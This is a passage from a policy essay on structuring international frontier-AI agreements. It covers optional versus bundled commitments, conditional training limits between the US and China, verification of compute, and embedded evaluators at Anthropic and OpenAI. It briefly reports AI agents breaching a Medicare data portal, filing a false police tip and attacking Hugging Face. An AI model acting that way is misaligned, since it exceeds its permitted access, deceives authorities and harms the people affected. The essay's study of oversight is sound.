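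The Track 1 members would choose the hosts two years ahead and set the Track 1 agenda, while each host would set the Track 2 agenda. The memo warns against building this on the existing network of government AI safety institutes, because China does not belong to it and might feel excluded.

This design sorts countries by subject and does not let them choose among commitments, so it is not a menu. A country in Track 2 could not take on a Track 1 commitment. But the two ideas could easily be combined. A small group could draft each commitment, and any state could then sign it, as happened with the gift baskets. That would help address the objection that a core group of a few states would be writing rules for everyone, which Russia raised about the nuclear summits' action plans. Russia, Brazil, Israel and Saudi Arabia are not on the suggested list for Track 1.

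### A binding treaty with a choice in it

A menu of AI commitments can also be legally binding. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened for signature a treaty that aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The first signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU.

During the talks, the United States and some other governments wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state chose otherwise, while the EU wanted it to cover companies as well. The negotiators agreed that every party must apply the treaty's principles to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. A party must also address the risks from all other companies, either by applying the same principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". It has to declare which it will do, and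 it can change its declaration later.

Whatever it chooses, each party must report to the others within two years, and then at regular intervals, on what it has done about both public bodies and companies. The choice is therefore public, and other governments can ask about it. Each party must also have some way of overseeing compliance at home.

The treaty's form is a better model for frontier AI than its content. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development until a system is ready for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could probably train a very dangerous model without any party breaking the treaty. China took no part in the negotiations, and the United States has signed but is not bound until it ratifies. Still,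 the United States was willing to sign a binding text on AI that left it free to decide how to treat its companies.

### The case for a single package

Supporters of a single package see the danger differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI far more capable than humans, it will probably kill everyone. On this view, restraint by most states gives little protection if one state goes ahead.

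In 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². The ban would start at a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

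Members would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors into monitored facilities, and forbid research that could make the limits useless. The draft lets members act against a state that pursues superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. They could begin with sanctions and, in the extreme case, sabotage or destroy its facilities. Optional commitments would make little sense here, because a state that declined the training limit could undo everything the others had done.

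Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a more moderate single package, the conditional AI safety treaty, in a 2025 review of earlier proposals. Above a threshold of computing power, every developer in a member state would have to undergo audits of its models, information security and management. The treaty is "conditional" because development would stop only if a network of government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable and ordered a pause. A government that doubts the danger could therefore join without giving up much, provided it trusted the institutes to judge fairly.

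How much one unrestrained developer matters depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose five countries each have one frontier project, with independent risks of causing a catastrophe. Four of the countries adopt safeguards that cut the risk from their projects by 90 percent, and the fifth does nothing.

| Risk from each project without safeguards | Total risk, no country acts | Total risk, four of five act |
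|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% |
| 90% | more than 99.9% | 93% |

In the first row, an agreement among four countries removes most of the danger, so waiting for the fifth would be a serious mistake. In the last row, the same agreement removes almost none of it. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a menu and supporters of a single package is about which row describes the real world. The numbers are only illustrative, and the risks would hardly be independent in practice, but anyone designing a treaty still has to judge how much a partial agreement would achieve.

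Relocation weakens the case for a menu even in the first row. If two of the four regulated projects moved to the fifth country to escape the safeguards, the total risk would rise from 2.8 to 6.3 percent. If all four moved, it would return to 9.6 percent, the same as with no safeguards. Climate targets are undermined in the same way when factories move to countries with weaker ones. A frontier project cannot move quickly because it needs vast amounts of power, chips and specialist staff, but companies already place new data centres wherever the terms are good.

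However, it would be hard to get states to join a single package. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The chemical weapons treaty was easier to agree on because the main powers no longer wanted most of the weapons, whereas the United States and China both expect frontier AI to bring great wealth and military advantage. A package that either could accept today would probably be too weak to address MIRI's argument.

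*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests strengthening the incentive through trade. An international agency would certify each state's rules on frontier AI, and states without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The chemical treaty also limits trade with outsiders. The import ban could work well on countries that hope to attract developers, since they have no other source of chips. It would work less well on China, which is building its own chips. The United States would also have to accept certification of rules that it does not want to write.

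### Five commitments, sorted by incentive

Tobey explained the nuclear summits by arguing that a state gained from securing its own material even if no other state followed. Some commitments in an AI agreement would also benefit a state that acted alone, but others would not. Five examples cover most of what governments and researchers have discussed.

**Protecting model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. A state that requires its developers to guard weights to a set standard protects its own companies' investment and keeps a powerful tool from criminals and rivals. It benefits regardless of what other states do, which makes this proposal the closest equivalent to guarding uranium. As with uranium, a thief needs only one poorly guarded site, provided the model kept there is capable enough.

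The parallel with nuclear security fails for developers that publish their weights, such as Mistral in France and many of the leading Chinese companies, because a security standard is pointless for a model that anyone can download. For China, committing to such a standard would mean giving up a strategy that has won its models users worldwide, and China is very unlikely to do that alone.

**Reporting serious incidents.** Governments have good reasons to require incident reporting at home, whether or not other countries do. The British bill on cyber security, for example, would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Sharing the reports abroad is slightly harder. Other countries learn from them, but the state that reports looks careless, and details of an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. These drawbacks are modest, and a state can reduce them by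 delaying the technical details. The greater risk is that a state with few reports looks safer than one that reports honestly, so a common definition of a serious incident would help.

**Admitting outside evaluators.** Whether a state would admit outside evaluators without others doing the same depends on who the evaluators are. A government gains from having its own experts test its companies' models, because it learns about dangers that the companies may have missed or played down. A state without such experts could gain from Britain's offer to lend some. But a rival's experts might learn how a model works or where its defences are weak, so neither the United States nor China would let in the other's experts unless the access was mutual. Evaluators from a neutral body might be acceptable earlier.

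**Declaring large training runs and data centres.** Domestic declarations are useful on their own, because a state can hardly manage the risk if it does not know what its own companies are training. Declarations to other states reveal information about economic and military strength, and a secretive country would give away much more than one whose data centres already appear in planning documents and company announcements. A state could probably declare its total computing capacity without others doing the same, but probably not the purpose and timing of individual training runs.

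**Limiting training above a threshold.** Of the five, only this one stops a state from doing something it expects to benefit from. Suppose two rivals each run a project with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. If neither stops, the total risk is 19 percent. A state that stops alone reduces the risk to 10 percent but gives its rival the lead. If both stop, the risk disappears and neither falls behind. Most governments would wait rather than stop alone, unless they were very worried about their own project or quite relaxed about their rival's lead.

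| Commitment | Does a state gain by acting alone? | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Yes, unless its developers publish them | Required wherever frontier models are developed |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, for the most part | Common core |
| Admit outside evaluators | Yes for its own or an ally's, no for a rival's | Optional at first, matched between rivals |
| Declare training runs and data centres | Yes at home, only partly abroad | Totals in the common core, details matched |
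| Limit training | Rarely | Matched between rivals |

A commitment can move from one row to another when beliefs about risk change. If American and Chinese leaders both came to share MIRI's view, each would want to stop its own project whatever the other did, and a training limit would be about as easy to agree on as a limit on smallpox research. They do not share that view now, which is part of the case for a menu.

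### A common core that applies to hosts

The simplest combination is a common core with optional items around it. Every participant would report serious incidents, declare its total computing capacity and state each year which other commitments it had accepted. Participants could then add commitments on evaluators or on helping other countries build expertise. The treaty data of Bernauer and colleagues weakly support this arrangement.

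The difficulty is security, which depends on the least careful state and so cannot be optional. But only a few states now host frontier developers, so the core could include obligations that apply only to hosts. If a company trained a model above an agreed threshold in a state's territory, that state would have to protect the weights and arrange an independent evaluation. Kenya or Portugal could accept this today with almost no burden, because the obligations would not apply until a frontier developer arrived.

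Such a rule would do more than a menu usually can to stop developers from relocating to escape safeguards. If 100 states accepted it, those developers would have far fewer places to go. The states most likely to refuse are those hoping to attract developers with light regulation, and a limit on chip exports might persuade some of them to accept. But the rule's effectiveness would depend on its threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a threshold set in 2027 could be out of date within a year or two, and the agreement would need a quick way to change it.

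The obligations would affect existing hosts immediately, so the United States and China might still refuse. If they did, it would be better to make the hosts' obligations a separate item than to drop them to get the two countries to sign. Other states could accept that item, in the hope that the United States and China would join later.

### Commitments that wait for named rivals

A training limit needs a different mechanism. A state could formally accept the limit but specify that it takes effect only once certain other states have accepted it too. Suppose the United States, China and Britain each accept on condition that the other two do. They can deposit their acceptances in any order, even years apart. The limit binds all three on the day the last acceptance arrives, so no state is bound before the others.

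This is a small single package inside a menu, and it relies on the kind of matching that raised contributions in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment.

Diplomats have used conditions of this kind before, with mixed results. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because the United States, China and India, among others, have not ratified it. Any state on such a list can block the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol required its members to cover a set share of the world's industrial emissions before it could take effect, so Russia became indispensable when the United States refused to ratify. Russia ratified only after the EU had backed its bid to join the WTO.

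The test ban treaty has been somewhat useful even though it has not entered into force. Its signatories built a worldwide network of stations that can detect explosions, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out nuclear tests between its opening for signature and 2025. A limit on AI training that was not yet in force might likewise give governments a reason to develop ways of measuring computing use before they need them.

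Vague conditions cause a different problem. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the EU promised to cut its emissions by 20 percent by 2020, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. The EU itself judged what was comparable, and it never raised its promise to 30 percent. A condition that names particular states and a particular legal step leaves much less room for argument about whether it has been met.

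For AI, the list should probably name only the United States and China. Nearly all the developers near the frontier are based in these two countries. If both accepted a limit, most other host countries would have little hope of overtaking them and could come under the limit soon afterwards. Adding Britain, France, Israel and the Gulf states would cover more developers from the start but would give each of those governments a veto over the rest.

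An agreement could also combine the condition about rivals with the one in the conditional safety treaty. It would take effect once both powers had joined, and the limit would apply once the safety institutes found the danger had become too great. This would require less of each government when it signs. But it adds a second point at which the agreement might fail to start, and if AI begins to improve itself, the time between the warning and the danger could be very short.

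A limit that depends on a rival's agreement also has no effect until the rival agrees. Governments would therefore do well to begin with incident reports and the protection of model weights, which do not require that agreement. Once the limit was in force, each power would keep to it only as long as it believed the other did, so both would need a way to verify compliance.

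## Which AI commitments could be verified under a menu

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors of an AI agreement would have to confirm that a state's declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. The second task is usually harder, because inspectors have to find a hidden data centre before they can examine it.

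Both tasks require a state to first make a declaration, and under a menu it may decline to do so. The five commitments discussed earlier also differ in what would count as keeping them and in who could see the evidence.

| Commitment | What would count as compliance | Who could see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declare training runs and data centres | A complete list of both above an agreed size | Other governments for data centres, mostly insiders for runs |
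| Report serious incidents | A report on every incident that meets the definition, by a deadline | The company, and sometimes the victim |
| Admit outside evaluators | Access on agreed minimum terms | The evaluators, and the public if they may describe the terms |
| Protect model weights | Developers meet a set security standard | Auditors with access to the developer |
| Limit training | No run above the threshold | Anyone who can establish what the chips are doing |

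### Chips are easier to find than training runs

Outsiders can already partly check a list of data centres. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, with a concentrated supply chain. Without any new technology, governments can compare a declaration with sales records, satellite images, electricity use and whistleblower reports. However, the MIRI draft relies heavily on intelligence agencies to find chips, so smaller states would depend on what larger ones chose to share.

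How well these methods work depends on the size of the training runs an agreement covers. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training project might achieve 40 percent of that. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. On these assumptions, a developer that wanted to finish a run in 100 days would need:

| Size of run (operations) | H100 chips | Electricity |
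|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | 4 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |

A facility for the largest training runs uses as much electricity as a town and is hard to hide. But the MIRI draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the equipment for a run of that size would fit in an ordinary building. This helps explain why the draft would also move every cluster of more than about 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to complete such a run, and a secret project with newer, faster chips would need fewer of them.

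Even a complete list of data centres would not show what the chips were used for. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and satellite images can't reliably distinguish the two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats declarations of how computing power is used as more sensitive than declarations of who owns it, so states are also likely to be more reluctant to declare use.

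### A training limit requires a look inside

Governments would ideally ban only dangerous AI, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes a proxy, checking that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. Inspectors would first exclude equipment too weak for such a run, such as personal computers, which would save money and spare people who pose very little risk. The inspectors would then check how owners were using the remaining chips.

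A state could show inspectors its training code, its data and records of intermediate results. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the calculations and check whether the results matched the records. They could do this today if a state let them into the building and showed them everything, but few states would.

Researchers are therefore working on methods that reveal less, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and ways to prove what a chip has calculated without revealing the model. All of these still need to be developed and tested against a state determined to cheat, so an agreement signed in 2027 should not depend on them.

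Better algorithms could still allow dangerous progress within the limit, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, and would enforce those restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This enforcement is probably the weakest part of their plan, because a few researchers working on a better algorithm are much harder to detect than a data centre.

### Stolen weights leave no gap

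To check how well a company protects its model weights, auditors can use methods that companies already use for other valuable data. They can read access logs, interview staff and hire people to attempt a break-in. Other governments would see only the auditors' conclusion, as with peer reviews of nuclear sites.

Theft of a model's weights is harder to detect than theft of uranium. A careful stocktake would show that uranium was missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed for years. The absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that a state has kept its promise to protect the weights, and auditors would have to judge the precautions themselves.

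### Incidents that reach governments late

Other governments can read the incident reports a state sends but cannot see the incidents it leaves out. Victims sometimes notice an incident, but one that happens inside a company may be known only to its staff.

In 2026 governments learned of AI incidents on their own systems months after they happened. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

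The Philadelphia case shows a problem with deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident. A company with poor monitoring can report an incident months after it happened and still comply, and may even have a reason not to look. An agreement could require companies to monitor their agents and to state in each report when the incident happened, when they discovered it and when they told the government. Others could then see where the delay arose, but they would still not know about unreported incidents.

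### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can look for what companies leave out. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack grew out of a problem much earlier in development. Apollo carries out embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right.

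In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to slow development, in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Anthropic gave this access to METR. OpenAI chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ considerably.

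| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, earlier review | An internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October 2026 | Offices, laptops and internal tools, roughly as for the company's own risk staff | No veto, but can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
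| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the earlier terms. The redaction categories in the October terms include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

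The most informative result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and saw internal data, including training compute. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

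Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. The categories it announced in October are narrower, so later reports may include more. METR was free to disclose that the redactions had affected its evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

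The access still revealed something the public could not have known. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing METR to publish this.

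OpenAI's programme is more limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

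Even when employees talk to evaluators, the evaluators may not be able to publish what they hear. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. The safeguard is useful because readers can at least tell whether an evaluator found nothing or was unable to look.

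Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. He argues that METR shares a research centre with AI company staff, that some of its employees have close social ties to them, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, but those terms give METR no legal powers either. A state that accepted this item would therefore need a law guaranteeing access. The agreement would also have to set minimum terms, because otherwise six weeks with a handful of models would count the same as an open-ended stay.

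### What inspectors might give away

The main objection to intrusive checks is that they expose secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish. Inspectors of a training limit would need some of this information. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their treaty could leak sensitive information but consider the risk worth taking.

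Thieves can also target inspectors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a digital key to public AI models, and in the other they probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a body that held information from every frontier developer would attract far more capable attackers.

Inspectors do not have to publish what they see. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, while the public gets a redacted version. An international body could receive evidence in confidence in the same way. Inspectors can also ask for less information. To check a training limit, they need to know how much computation a run used, but they may not need to know what makes the model good.

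These replies work better against commercial rivals than against hostile governments. Neither the Chinese nor the American government would have much reason to trust a non-profit from the other country to summarise evidence that the government cannot see itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear arms control has used both multilateral checks by the IAEA and direct inspections by the United States and the Soviet Union of each other. A neutral body would probably protect secrets better, but the two powers might believe only their own inspectors. The MIRI draft therefore supports independent checks by each of them.

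The objection is therefore strongest against letting a rival examine individual training runs, and much weaker against declaring total computing capacity. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that companies can tolerate a fair amount of access by evaluators from the host country or an ally if the companies control what becomes public. The chemical weapons treaty shows that states may also accept intrusive inspections while still limiting them.

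### Three states with different lists

Under a single package, inspectors apply the same rules to every state. Under a menu with five optional items, a state can accept any of 32 combinations, including none, so inspectors have to establish which commitments it made before they can judge whether it has broken one.

Suppose state X agrees to declare its data centres and training runs, and to train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations. State Y accepts only the limit on operations, and state Z agrees only to report incidents.

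X declares 50,000 chips equivalent to H100s. On the assumptions used above, these could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, enough for six runs at the limit. If X's records account for 90 percent of this capacity, the remaining 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations are too few for a banned run that year. If they account for only 80 percent, the remaining operations, about 1.3 × 10²⁶, are enough. X therefore has to explain at least 84 percent of its capacity to rule out a banned run.

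With a limit of 10²⁴, X would have to account for more than 99.8 percent of its computing capacity, because all its chips together could complete such a run in 14 hours. A low limit may be safer, but it requires almost complete records.

This test shows only that X's figures are consistent. X could have falsified its records or hidden another 50,000 chips. Sales records and satellite images might reveal the chips, but outsiders would need access to the data centres to check X's own records. X has not accepted outside evaluators, so other states would have to trust much of X's account of its chips and records.

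Y's compliance is harder to check. Other governments may be able to estimate how many chips Y has, but Y has not told them how it uses those chips. They would probably notice a breach only if a Y company released a model clearly too capable to have come from a smaller training run, or if an insider came forward. They might never learn of a model that the company kept for internal use.

A state that sends few incident reports may have careful companies, or its companies may report very little. Outside evaluators with access to company records could help settle which. If they searched a random sample of records and found 20 serious incidents, of which the state had reported 8, they could estimate that it reports about 40 percent of serious incidents. Without such access, the number of reports is a poor basis for ranking states.

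Y and Z have also left items blank, and a blank can mean several things. Z may have no frontier developers, may lack the staff to carry out a commitment, or may want to keep its options open. The agreement should therefore require an answer on every item, with a reason if a state declines. Climate reporting rules similarly require a developing country that claims an exception to explain what capacity it lacks. If every state also had to declare its total computing capacity, others could check some of the answers. For example, a state that declared 50,000 advanced chips would struggle to argue that a training limit was irrelevant to it.

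### Which items belong together

Verification is a reason to include incident reports and figures for total computing capacity in the common core suggested earlier. Incident reports are useful even when others cannot fully check them, and capacity figures make other checks possible. The core should also include a duty to respond on every item. All three could begin with existing methods.

The other items need stricter rules. A state should be able to admit outside evaluators without accepting anything else, because their findings are useful in themselves. But a promise to protect weights would have to come with access for auditors, since nobody else can judge the precautions. A training limit would need both detailed declarations of training runs and people with access to check them. This reduces the 32 combinations to five:

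- The core alone
- The core and outside evaluators
- The core, evaluators and protected weights
- The core, evaluators and a training limit with detailed declarations
- All of these

If states that host frontier developers also had to protect weights and admit evaluators, only the training limit would remain optional for them.

These links between items would make the menu more demanding, and some states might stay out. Y, for instance, might be willing to announce a limit but not to declare its training runs. The agreement could still record Y's announcement, marked as unverified. But if X had made its limit conditional on Y's, an unverified promise should not bring X's limit into force. Otherwise X would have to give up training runs under a limit that others could verify, in return for a promise from Y that X had no way to check.
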